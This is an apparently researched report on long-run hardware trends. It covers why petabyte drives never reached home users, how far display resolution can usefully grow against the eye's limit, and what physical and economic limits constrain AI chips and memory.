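Gray was nearly right for the first decade, as a terabyte became 50 times cheaper in nine years. In the next decade, the price fell only about twelvefold, to roughly $16 in 2019. That figure may overstate the fall, since the best-value desktop drives of 2009 already cost less than $200 per terabyte. Since 2019, the price has risen by about 70%. If Gray's rate had continued, a petabyte would now cost about $63.

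The 2026 figure is for a 20-terabyte drive that Kretzschmar bought for $249.99 in November 2024 and found for sale two years later at $549.99. Fifty of these drives hold a petabyte and cost about $27,500, but that includes no spare capacity for recovering data when a drive fails. At a typical failure rate of about 1% a year, an owner of fifty drives would lose one about every two years. Facebook protects older data by adding four blocks of check data to every ten blocks of content, so it can rebuild the content after losing any four blocks. With the same protection, a personal petabyte would need seventy drives, costing about $38,500.

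Most of the recent price increase comes from AI. *The Rise In Drive Prices Is Being Driven By AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that demand from AI data centers has doubled the price of both hard drives and flash drives. *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled* (Loynds, 2026) attributes part of the increase to disruptions in the supply of helium, which manufacturers use to fill high-capacity drives. Business customers have seen a similar rise. A 30-terabyte hard drive cost $1,216 in August 2026, up from $495 a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*.

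Supply is responding slowly to demand. Seagate has committed most of its high-capacity output under contracts that run into 2028, according to a report on its October earnings call (鲍, 2026, *希捷电话会：产能已锁至2028*). It plans to meet demand by putting more data on each drive rather than building more drives. Its own cost per terabyte used to fall by 15% a year but is now falling by only around 5%, because the components it buys from other companies have become more expensive.

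Still, AI can't be the main reason people don't own a petabyte. It has raised prices for only a year or two, and in 2023, before the increase, a petabyte cost $11,000. Rosenthal dates the slowdown to 2010, the year before floods in Thailand shut down nearly half the world's drive production. Drive prices almost doubled after the floods and then fell slowly. By 2014, a terabyte cost more than seven times what it would have if the earlier trend had continued.

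The slowdown also changed the cost of keeping data indefinitely. Suppose that one year of storage costs C and the price falls by a fraction r each year. The total cost of storing the data forever is then

C + C(1 − r) + C(1 − r)² + … = C ÷ r

If prices fall at Gray's rate of 37% a year, storing something forever costs 2.7 times as much as storing it for the first year, so anyone who could afford to store it for three years could afford to store it forever. If prices fall 13% a year, the total is 7.7 times the first year's cost. If prices stay flat, the total grows without limit.

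If hard drive prices start from $27.50 per terabyte and resume their 13% annual fall of 2012–2025, a petabyte would cost $2,000 in about 19 years, around 2045. That is the price of a top graphics card. Brooks's 20 petabytes for $400 would arrive in the late 2070s. New technology seems unlikely to speed this up much in the near term. Lauhoff and Shahidi see no viable alternative to hard drives, flash and tape within ten years, and they describe DNA storage, which encodes data in synthetic molecules, as slow and expensive.

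### Did streaming remove the need?

Another explanation is that people stopped wanting bigger drives. Growth in the early 2000s had implied that petabyte disks would arrive in about 2016. The largest drives that year held about 10 terabytes, as the science writer Brian Hayes noted in a passage quoted in *a good hardware story* (2016). Hayes asked in 2016 what had happened to the petabyte disk. Boing Boing (2016) summarizes his answer as being that capacity had grown so quickly that people had enough, and engineers turned to making storage and networks faster.

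Streaming also gave people most of what Brooks wanted a huge iPod for. Gray estimated that about 500,000 films at DVD quality would fill a petabyte. A streaming company can store its films once, with some spare copies, and serve millions of customers, while Brooks's plan required a separate petabyte for every teenager. Personal photos and documents moved to data centers too. The Next Platform (2016) predicted that the large cloud companies would have to keep using hard drives because people had given them so much data to store. That has largely happened. Seagate sends 90% of the capacity it ships to data centers, and Tom's Hardware calls laptop hard drives "an almost extinct category".

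Weak consumer demand does not explain why density stalled. Cloud companies buy hundreds of thousands of drives and would have bought denser ones. Manufacturers spent more than a decade trying to make heat-assisted recording work, which they would have been unlikely to do if nobody wanted denser drives. Density also stalled close to the limit that Kryder had predicted on physical grounds in 2006, before streaming video was a large business.

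Demand does explain why people own so much less storage than they could afford. In November 2024, a 20-terabyte hard drive cost $250, yet most new laptops came with a terabyte or less. Buyers preferred small flash drives, which are faster and have no moving parts, to large hard drives. Even people who record their lives don't need a petabyte at the start, because the recordings build up gradually. Bell and Gray's 20 gigabytes of video a day comes to 7.3 terabytes a year. Storing that would have cost $91 at 2024 prices and costs about $200 now. With modern compression, their data rate is enough for high-definition video. Plenty of people could pay that much, but very few record their lives. Privacy is one likely reason. The MyLifeBits experience suggests another: people rarely look at what they have saved.

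Drive physics is the more important reason people don't have a petabyte. If a petabyte cost $63, computer makers could include one in every PC, whether or not buyers asked for it. Because it costs $27,500, only people with a definite use for it would consider buying one, and streaming has removed the most common use.

### What bulk storage does for AI

AI companies need large datasets to train their models, but the text in those datasets takes up surprisingly little space. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025. A token of English averages about four bytes, so

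36 × 10^12 tokens × 4 bytes = 144 × 10^12 bytes, or 144 terabytes

That would fit on eight of the 20-terabyte drives that Kretzschmar priced, at a cost of $4,400, or on four of Seagate's largest drives. The leading American companies don't publish the size of their datasets. If one used 100 trillion tokens, the text would occupy 400 terabytes, or twenty of the 20-terabyte drives. Gray estimated that everything ever printed would come to about a petabyte of text, which would fit on fifty of them.

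Drive speed is not a serious obstacle either. A hard drive reads about 250 megabytes per second, so it takes about 22 hours to read 20 terabytes. Eight drives reading in parallel could deliver all 144 terabytes in a day, while training a large model takes weeks or months. The fast memory attached to AI chips is a tighter constraint, which a later section covers.

A hobbyist could therefore store enough text to train a frontier model but could not afford the computing power to train it. This would still be true if drives had improved as quickly as Brooks and Gray expected.

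Video takes much more space. At Bell and Gray's rate of 2 gigabytes an hour, a hundred million hours of video would fill 200 petabytes, or 10,000 of the 20-terabyte drives. AI systems also produce data that companies want to keep, including generated images and videos, logs of AI agents' actions, and copies of partly trained models. In a Seagate presentation, *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era*, Trantham (2026) says people were creating 11 million videos a day with OpenAI's Sora 2. Seagate benefits from predictions of endless demand, but its customers' orders, placed several years ahead, support them.

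The speed of the change surprised even people in the industry. In a presentation for Western Digital, Landsman (2025) said AI was still a fairly small part of hard drive demand, but that this part would more than double each year until 2028. He also said flash cost about six times as much per terabyte as hard drives, and expected the same ratio in 2030. A year later, the ratio was 18.6, according to figures from VDURA, a company that sells storage systems that combine flash and hard drives.

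VDURA prices a 25-petabyte storage system for AI at $12.9 million with both flash and hard drives, or $51.6 million with only flash. Even the all-flash version would add less than 0.2% to the $35.8 billion cost of a data center such as Colossus 2. AI companies can therefore keep buying drives at prices that put off home users.

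## How far can display resolution usefully grow?

Making a display sharper is useful only until the viewer can't see the difference, which for a typical viewer happens between 60 and 94 pixels per degree, depending on what is on the screen. Good phones and 4K televisions already reach this range at normal viewing distances. Virtual-reality headsets don't, but they need only about six times as many pixels as the sharpest model on sale in 2026. Computing speed has no such limit, because people can always give a faster computer a larger problem.

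### The limit of the eye

The usual figure of 60 pixels per degree comes from the letter chart that the ophthalmologist Herman Snellen designed in the 19th century. A person with 20/20 vision can read letters five minutes of arc tall, with strokes one minute thick. A minute is a sixtieth of a degree, so one pixel per stroke width gives 60. However, many young people with healthy eyes see better than 20/20, and reading a letter is a different task from noticing slight blur in an image.

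Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, measured the limit for displays directly. They mounted a 27-inch 4K monitor on a motorized track and showed 18 people patterns of fine stripes. Each trial had two intervals, and the participant had to say which one contained the stripes. Moving the monitor away made the stripes look finer, until the participant could no longer tell them from a plain patch. They moved the monitor instead of rescaling the stripes because a monitor can reproduce a pattern exactly only at its own resolution or at that resolution divided by a whole number. At any other resolution, software has to resample the image, which changes the pattern.

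| Pattern | Limit when looking straight at it (pixels per degree) | Reduction 10° away from the gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 94 | 2.3 times |
| Red and green | 89 | 4.9 times |
| Yellow and violet | 53 | 4.8 times |

Some people could see stripes at up to 120 pixels per degree. Almost every compressed image and video format stores color at half the resolution of brightness, and the color results cast doubt on this shortcut. The eye's limit for yellow and violet is low enough to justify it, but the limit for red and green is nearly as high as for black and white.

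The figure of 94 pixels per degree is a strict standard. The participants, mostly students or members of the laboratory, had an average age of 25 and viewed very high-contrast patterns in a dark room. Photographs and films rarely have that much contrast in their finest details. Text often does, and the limit was about the same when 12 of the participants compared sharp text with slightly coarser text. For watching films, 60 pixels per degree may be enough, but a screen for reading could benefit from 94. A current iPhone, with 460 pixels per inch, provides 96 pixels per degree when held 12 inches away.

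### What a perfect headset would need

Consider a headset that covers 100 by 100 degrees for each eye, with equal sharpness everywhere:

- At 60 pixels per degree, it needs 6,000 × 6,000 = 36 million pixels per eye.
- At 94 pixels per degree, it needs 9,400 × 9,400 = 88 million pixels per eye.

If the sharper headset shows 90 frames a second and uses 24 bits for each pixel, the uncompressed data rate for two eyes is

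88.4 million × 2 × 90 × 24 = about 380 gigabits per second

A DisplayPort 2.1 cable carries at most 80 gigabits per second. The graphics card would also have to produce 32 times as many pixels per second as it does for a 4K game at 60 frames a second.

Most of this work would be wasted, because the eye sees fine detail only near the point it is looking at. Eye-tracked rendering, also called foveated rendering, uses small cameras to follow the eye and draws only that part of the image at full sharpness. The measurements by Ashraf and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the saving. Suppose the headset draws the image in three zones, each as sharp as the average viewer can see at its inner edge:

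| Angle from the point of gaze | Pixels per degree | Area (square degrees) | Pixels (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 94 | 314 | 2.8 |
| 10–20° | 41 | 942 | 1.6 |
| Beyond 20° | 22 | 8,743 | 4.2 |
| Total | | about 10,000 | 8.6 |

The number of pixels falls about tenfold, and the data rate drops to 37 gigabits per second. But peripheral vision varies widely between people. To satisfy 95% of viewers, the outer zone would need 35 pixels per degree, which would raise the total to about 15 million pixels and reduce the saving to sixfold. Drawing color more coarsely than brightness in the outer zones would recover some of the lost saving.

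These figures are based on an eye tracker that is never wrong or late. When the eye jumps to a new point, the headset has to sharpen the image there before the viewer notices the blur. The panel still needs all 88 million pixels, since the viewer might look anywhere.

One laboratory design avoids the second problem by laying a small, sharp image over a wide, coarse one. *Foveated near-eye display for mixed reality using liquid crystal photonics* calculates that if the sharp image is 15 degrees across, the coarse one needs only 10 pixels per degree. That figure relies on older estimates of peripheral vision. In the 2025 measurements, viewers could still resolve 41 pixels per degree at 10 degrees from the gaze, so many would probably notice the blur.

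### Images on the retina

In a book written in the late 1990s, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use glasses with a tiny laser that projected images onto the retina. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) graded this "Correct", citing devices from Microvision, Brother and NEC and their use by the US Army. Kurzweil argued that he had not predicted such displays would be common.

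That defense works for the book, which said only that the glasses would be "used", but not for a talk Kurzweil gave in February 2005. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* quotes him as promising that by 2010 images written to the retina would provide "full-immersion virtual reality". All eight headsets ranked in *Highest Resolution VR Headset 2026* (2026) still use ordinary panels behind lenses. Retinal projection would not remove the limit on useful resolution, because the laser's light still has to pass through the pupil and land on the same light-sensitive cells. Its main advantage would be smaller glasses.

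### Headsets

In 2016, Michael Abrash, chief scientist at Facebook's headset company Oculus, made a more testable forecast. Road to VR's *Oculus Chief Scientist Predicts the Next 5 Years of VR Technology* reports that he expected headsets in 2021 to have about 4,000 × 4,000 pixels per eye, 30 pixels per degree, a 140-degree field of view and variable focus, which lets the eyes focus on near and far objects as they do in real life. Headsets at the time had 1,080 × 1,200 pixels per eye and a field of view of about 100 degrees. Abrash thought the forecast depended on eye-tracked rendering, which he considered its riskiest part because eyelids and pupils vary so much between people.

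Two years later, Abrash called the forecast "pretty much on track", though about a year late, according to Road to VR's *Oculus Chief Scientist Dives Deep Into the Near Future of AR & VR*. The evidence included Half Dome, a prototype with a 140-degree view that Oculus never sold. The best-known headset of 2021, the Quest 2, had 1,832 × 1,920 pixels per eye, less than a quarter of the number Abrash forecast.

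By 2026, one headset on sale came close to Abrash's forecast. Pimax's Crystal Super has 3,840 × 3,840 pixels per eye and is sold with a choice of optics. Pimax's *Why Do Two "4K" VR Headsets Look So Different?* gives the widest version a field of view of 140 degrees, though it acknowledges that some reviewers measured 125 to 130. The headset also has eye tracking, which worried Abrash most but proved one of the easier parts to bring to market. It still lacks variable focus, so the forecast had not fully come true five years after its target date.

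Headset makers' sharpness figures need some care. Pimax's ratings are much higher than its own rule of thumb, pixels divided by field of view, would give:

| Headset | Pixels across, per eye | Horizontal view | Published pixels per degree | Pixels ÷ view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimax Crystal Super, 57 PPD version | 3,840 | 106° | 57 | 36 |
| Pimax Crystal Super, Ultrawide | 3,840 | 140° | 50 | 27 |
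| Apple Vision Pro | about 3,660 | about 100° | 34 | 37 |
| Bigscreen Beyond 2 | 2,560 | 108° | 32 | 24 |
| Meta Quest 3 | 2,064 | 110° | 25 | 19 |

The last column is somewhat too low because each eye sees less than the headset's full width, which explains part of the difference. Lenses can also concentrate pixels in the middle of the view, and Bigscreen says its figure is a peak. Pimax's 57 is therefore probably the sharpness at the center, with a coarser image toward the edges. PCGamesN's reviewer called the Pimax headset's image quality the best they had experienced in VR, but sometimes found the gain over lesser headsets to be a steady improvement rather than a sudden jump to "Retina-level clarity". The headset costs about $1,600, weighs 879 grams and needs a powerful PC.

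Other manufacturers get sharpness by narrowing the view. Meta's VR Glasses will have fewer pixels than the Bigscreen headset, but Meta claims 37 pixels per degree, which is possible because the view is only 70 by 66 degrees. The glasses weigh only 100 grams, according to *Meta VR Glasses Officially Announced, Shipping Spring 2027 For $1300* (Heaney, 2026).

The highest resolution on sale in a headset rose from 1.3 million pixels per eye in 2016 to 14.7 million in 2026, doubling about every three years. If that rate continued, headsets would reach 88 million pixels per eye in about 2034. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, and manufacturers may prefer to make headsets lighter. Still, this sixfold gain is much smaller than the 600-fold gain a desktop graphics card needs to reach an exaflop at FP4.

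### Televisions

Televisions show what happens when resolution passes the limit. An 8K set has 7,680 × 4,320 pixels, four times as many as a 4K set. *TV's New Year's resolution* (Westcott, Calugar-Pop and Tarigoppula, December 2020) predicted that 8K sets would bring in $5 billion in 2021. Analysts in 2019 had forecast 2021 sales of up to 3.72 million sets, according to SamMobile (2026), but sales peaked at fewer than 390,000 in 2022. RedShark News puts 8K at about 0.1% of television sales today. TCL, Sony and LG have stopped making 8K sets, leaving Samsung as the only major brand with new ones.

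Godwin (2026), in *Whatever happened to 8K TVs?*, blames both the near-absence of 8K programs and the limits of eyesight. The second explanation seems stronger. A viewer who sits 2.5 meters from a 65-inch television gets:

- 58 pixels per degree from full HD
- 116 from 4K
- 233 from 8K

Moving from full HD to 4K takes this viewer past the limit of 94, so the improvement is visible, but going on to 8K adds only detail that the average eye can't see. If 8K had looked clearly better, studios would have had more reason to produce programs for it. On a smaller 44-inch screen at the same distance, according to the University of Cambridge, neither 4K nor 8K improves on 2,560 × 1,440 pixels.

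A 4K screen reaches 94 pixels per degree at a distance of about 2.5 times its height, so a viewer who sits closer than that could see extra detail on an 8K screen. For a 65-inch television, this means sitting less than two meters away. Few living rooms are arranged like that, and manufacturers now compete on color and brightness instead. The Tom's Guide article *It's the beginning of the end of 8K TVs, but that's OK* predicts that the next luxury feature will be RGB LED, a new type of backlight.

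With 8K televisions, unlike petabyte drives, manufacturers built the product and hardly anyone bought it.

### What graphics did for AI

A sharper screen doesn't make an AI model more capable, because the model computes the same answer whatever display the user reads it on. Displays did help AI indirectly, because people who wanted better-looking games paid for the chips that researchers later used to train neural networks.

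A game has to work out the colors of millions of pixels dozens of times a second. It can calculate most pixels independently, so a graphics chip (GPU) has many simple arithmetic units that work at the same time. This design also suits neural networks, because each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, and a chip can do this for thousands of neurons at once. In 2007, NVIDIA released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics chips for calculations unrelated to graphics.

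The best-known result came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered an image-recognition contest. Their network, AlexNet, had 60 million adjustable weights and learned from 1.2 million labeled images. They trained it in five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost about $500 each when new. The network didn't fit in one card's three gigabytes of memory, so they split it across both. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. Neural networks soon became the standard method for image recognition.

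Gamers had paid for most of those cards' development, since NVIDIA still earned most of its revenue from graphics. Without gamers, researchers might have gotten similar chips from makers of scientific computers, but probably later and at a higher price.

Higher display resolution accounted for only a small part of the demand for faster graphics chips. A GTX 580 could do 1.58 trillion FP32 operations per second, or about 13,000 for each pixel of a full HD game at 60 frames a second. An RTX 5090 can do about 105 trillion, or about 210,000 for each pixel of a 4K game at the same frame rate. Speed grew 66-fold, but the number of pixels grew only fourfold. The rest of the speed went into more work on each pixel, such as realistic light and shadow, so the eye's limit on resolution did not stop graphics from using faster chips.

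AI now draws part of the image. In 2018, GamesBeat reported Abrash's prediction that deep learning would help fill in detail in eye-tracked headset images. On desktop graphics cards, NVIDIA's DLSS software has the chip draw each frame of a game at low resolution, and a neural network enlarges it. The version released with the RTX 5090 can also generate up to three extra frames for every one the chip draws. If the chip draws a quarter of the pixels in one frame out of four, it renders only a sixteenth of the displayed pixels conventionally, and AI generates the rest.

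The added detail is a guess based on the network's training images and the frames it has already processed. A plausible guess is usually good enough for a game, but in a video recording it can't reliably recover a face or license plate that the camera didn't capture, however many pixels the screen has.

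## What limits further growth in chips and memory?

Heat and the movement of data now limit chips more than the number of transistors does. Until about 2005, smaller transistors made chips faster without making each square millimeter much harder to cool. Since then, designers have relied on more cores, circuits specialized for AI and less precise numbers, and some of these methods have little further gain to offer. Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. By one estimate, ordinary chip technology can still become a few hundred times more energy-efficient, which would take a little under twenty years at the current rate.

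### Why shrinking stopped making chips faster

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the arithmetic. Suppose all lengths and voltages shrink by a factor κ, typically 1.4 for each generation of chips. Then κ² times as many switches (gates) fit in the same area, each works κ times faster, and each has a capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to switch, that is κ times smaller. The power used per unit of area is

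gates × capacitance × clock rate × voltage² = κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ)² = 1

Under a rule called Dennard scaling, each new generation of chips uses the same power per square millimeter as the last, even though each square millimeter holds twice as many gates running 40% faster.

Dennard scaling worked only while voltages kept falling. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, but a little current leaks through even when it is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains that temperature sets the scale of this effect, and temperature doesn't fall as transistors shrink. Supply voltages fell roughly in line with transistor size from the mid-1990s until the early 2000s, then almost stopped falling. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026)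 adds that the insulating layer inside the transistor leaks badly once it is less than seven atoms thick.

If the voltage stays fixed, the formula gives κ² instead of 1, so power density (power per unit of area) doubles with each generation. If designers also hold the clock rate fixed, power density still rises by 40%. Chips could tolerate little further increase, because designers had been raising clock rates faster than Dennard's rule allowed, and power density had already grown 30-fold since the 1980s. Clock rates stalled between 2004 and 2007. NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, runs at 1.83 gigahertz, slower than the fastest desktop processors of 2002.

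### More cores and matrix units

Designers responded by making chips do more things at once. Two circuits running at half speed do as much work as one at full speed, and they use less energy because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. This helps only if a program has enough independent work to divide up, which neural networks have and many ordinary programs lack.

AI chips also save energy on instructions. A processor has to fetch and decode each instruction before it can do any arithmetic. According to slides from the MLSys conference, a 16-bit multiply-and-add spends 20 times as much energy on this overhead as on the arithmetic. NVIDIA's matrix units carry out a block of multiplications and additions with one instruction, which cuts the overhead to 16–22% of the arithmetic energy. Removing the rest would save less than a fifth of the total, so most of the possible saving has already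 been made.

NVIDIA slides published by the National Academies break down the growth in the speed of a single AI chip between 2012 and 2024, which came to about 5,000 times:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number (32 to 4) | 32 | Very little |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5 | Little |
| Smaller transistors | 3 | Some, but slow |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | Depends on the model |
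| More silicon per chip | 2 | Some, at a higher cost in money and power |

The table counts part of the gain from extra transistors in other rows, because the matrix units and the larger chips also needed them. The factor for smaller transistors is therefore lower than the growth in transistor count on NVIDIA's top chip, which rose from 7 billion in 2012 to 208 billion in 2024.

An earlier version of the breakdown, NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), stops at the H100, which was about 1,000 times faster than the 2012 chip. Between the two versions, speed rose another fivefold. Halving the number of bits doubled the speed, doubling the silicon doubled it again, and better transistors added only about 20%.

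### Why the step from 32 bits to 4 can't be repeated

Lower precision saves so much because multiplying shorter numbers takes far fewer steps. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so two 32-bit numbers need 1,024 small steps and two 4-bit numbers need only 16. The energy also falls by a factor of 64, at least for the multiplication itself. For the chip as a whole, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a more modest rule that halving the precision roughly doubles the speed.

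Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching the minimum of one bit. By Epoch AI's rule, those two would make chips at most four times faster, and accuracy would probably suffer long before precision reached one bit. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, told The Next Platform that he didn't expect precision to go much below 4 bits for this reason.

Even the move to 4 bits is incomplete. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports training a language model in 4-bit numbers on trillions of tokens, with accuracy comparable to 8-bit training. But *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which compared several methods on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, found that some layers had to stay at higher precision. The format also stores a shared 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes up 4.5 bits.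 A 2-bit format with the same scaling would take up 2.5 bits per number, a reduction of less than half.

In 2024, a team at Microsoft used even lower precision for part of the calculation. It trained models whose weights could only be −1, 0 or 1, but the numbers those weights multiplied still had 8 bits. Such methods may make models cheaper to run, but they can't produce another 32-fold gain.

### The memory wall

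*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that every two years the peak speed of server chips tripled, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6 times and the bandwidth of links between chips grew 1.4 times. Compounded over the twenty years studied, these rates make arithmetic about 59,000 times faster, memory bandwidth 110 times higher and link bandwidth 29 times higher. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

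It matters most when a language model writes an answer. The model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Consider a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), stored as one byte each. To produce a token, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so for a single user it can produce at most

3,350 gigabytes per second ÷ 70 gigabytes = 48 tokens per second

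The chip's arithmetic units could handle far more. Each token needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 140 billion operations. The H100 can do nearly 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for 14,000 tokens. With one user, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling their speed would not speed up the answer, but storing the parameters in 4 bits would double the limit to 96 tokens per second.

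Companies get around much of this by batching, which means answering many users at once. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every user's next token. If an H100 had to read only the parameters, it could serve nearly 300 users at 48 tokens per second each before arithmetic became the limit.

In practice, memory fills up sooner. For each conversation, the model stores intermediate results in a key-value cache, which grows with every token. In a model built like Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the cache takes about 0.16 megabytes per token at one byte per number. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the parameters leave 10 gigabytes free, enough for about 30 conversations of 2,000 tokens. The chip must read all 80 gigabytes at each step, so it completes 42 steps a second and produces about 1,250 tokens a second across all conversations. That is 26 times as many as when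 it serves one user, but still less than a tenth of what the arithmetic units could handle. Companies spread large models over many chips partly to make room for bigger batches.

Batching also gives data centers an advantage over home computers, since a person asking one question at a time has nothing to batch.

Training and reading a user's prompt are less affected because the chip can process all the tokens of a text at the same time. But recent trends in AI make the memory problem worse, as Ma and Patterson (2026) point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and users give models ever longer documents.

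### Faster memory and what it costs

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. According to Ma and Patterson, a stack delivered 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 and delivers about 2,000 in 2026, a doubling roughly every three years. Taller stacks are harder to make, and the price of HBM per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025. Ordinary memory got cheaper over about the same period, although a shortage pushed up all memory prices in 2026. The capacity of individual memory chips is also growing more slowly. It used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest quadrupling has taken more than ten.

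Memory is now the main cost of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Processors accounted for about 13%. These shares are uncertain by several percentage points, but not by enough to change their order.

AI companies have still added bandwidth quickly by buying more chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second, growing 4.1-fold a year. That would be enough to read the 70-billion-parameter model a billion times a second. Most of this growth comes from the number of chips, so it doesn't mean that engineers have solved the memory wall. It also can't continue at this rate without new factories, because in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 90% of the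 world's HBM but only 12% of its advanced processor production.

Engineers have several ways to bring data and arithmetic closer together:

- **On-chip memory.** Cerebras and Groq tried to keep whole models in the very fast memory on the processor itself. Language models outgrew it, and both companies had to add external memory.
- **High-bandwidth flash.** Stacked flash chips could hold ten times as much as HBM and read it about as fast. But flash takes longer to start each read and wears out with repeated writing, so it suits a model's fixed parameters better than its constantly changing cache.
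- **Processors under or on top of memory.** Putting some of the arithmetic in the bottom layer of an HBM stack would cut the power used to move data by two to three times. Denser designs could also raise bandwidth, but stacked chips have less surface through which to lose heat.

Ma and Patterson think these last two are promising. They are more doubtful about putting arithmetic inside the memory chips themselves, because software would have to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to exchange data.

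### How little energy can a calculation use?

In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature (300 K), the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Switching a gate in a modern chip takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about 35,000 times the limit.

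CMOS, the technology in nearly all of today's processors, can't close that gap completely. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient it could become. At Landauer's limit, heat would keep flipping bits at random, so a reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times more energy. A 4-bit operation requires between 30 and 3,000 switches. The chip also has to charge the wires between them, which in many designs already uses more energy than the transistors do.

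"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" gives a central estimate of at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way, so the limit could be 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. The H100 figure is for 16-bit operations, and the comparison assumes that each takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit operation.

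Real chips don't save that much energy at low precision, because they also use energy for control and for moving data. NVIDIA's B300, from 2025, does 15 petaflops at FP4 on 1,400 watts, or about 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per joule. Based on this 4-bit figure, efficiency may still be able to improve by a factor of 440. Epoch AI finds that leading AI chips become about 40% more efficient each year. At that rate, they would reach the estimated limit in about 18 years, around 2043. An error of a factor of five would move that date by only five years.

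The same estimate shows whether a desktop graphics card could ever reach an exaflop on the 575 watts that an RTX 5090 draws:

| Precision | Maximum speed at 575 watts | Minimum power for an exaflop |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 2.7 exaflops | 210 watts |
| FP16 | 0.17 exaflops | 3,400 watts |
| FP64 | 0.01 exaflops | 54,000 watts |

An FP4 exaflop is within the limit but would need most of the remaining improvement. The earlier projection of an FP16 exaflop by 2046 fails on the central estimate unless the card draws as much power as a large electric oven. A 64-bit exaflop at home looks out of reach with this technology, though the FP64 figure is rougher because the rule that energy grows with the square of the number of bits is less reliable for long numbers.

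Other technologies could go further. Reversible computing avoids erasing information and recovers most of the energy stored in the circuit instead of turning it into heat, so Landauer's limit doesn't apply in the same way. Ho and colleagues left it out, along with optical and analog computing, because it would require a fundamental redesign of chips. In *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law*, Shalf (2020) noted that new types of transistor have historically taken about ten years to go from the lab to commercial production, and found no demonstrated technology that was an obvious replacement for CMOS.

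### Have predictions of the end been right?

Engineers have predicted the end of progress in chips many times:

| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Chips are close to their limits | Progress sped up |
| 1996 | Progress may end in about a decade | Clock rates stalled on schedule, but transistor counts kept growing |
| 2015 | Industry roadmap: transistors stop shrinking in 2021 | Shrinking slowed but continued |
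| 2020 | Shalf: Moore's law flattens by 2025 | Nearly right for transistors, wrong so far for AI performance |

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes how manufacturers overcame earlier obstacles to shrinking chip components. In the mid-1970s, the smallest details on a chip were about 3 micrometers across, barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Engineers also worried about heat, interference between wires and radiation that erased memory cells. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths of light, lowered voltages and found better insulators. Moravec, a robotics researcher, concluded that "where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way."

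Moravec dismissed the warnings of 1996 for the same reason, but they were partly correct. The articles said that factories were becoming too expensive at nearly a billion dollars each, yet companies now pay around $20 billion for a leading one. The articles also warned about leakage and heat, which did end Dennard scaling about a decade later. Moravec expected new devices such as single-electron transistors to take over if ordinary ones reached their limits, but none has.

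This makes Moravec's argument weaker today. By his own account, the solutions in the 1970s had been in research laboratories for years before anyone needed them. When Shalf looked for a successor to today's transistors in 2020, laboratories had many candidates but no clear winner.

Shalf's own forecast was good on transistors. TSMC, which makes nearly all leading AI chips, says its 2-nanometer process fits only about 15% more transistors into the same area than its previous process. ("2-nanometer" is a product name; the gates of neighboring transistors on a "3-nanometer" chip are 48 nanometers apart.) The forecast also holds up fairly well for scientific computing. El Capitan does less than 25% more 64-bit work per watt than Frontier did in 2022. *Predicting the Future of Supercomputing* (Atchley, Badia and colleagues, 2025) says that most new gains for scientific simulation come from putting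 more silicon in each package, which raises cost and power use.

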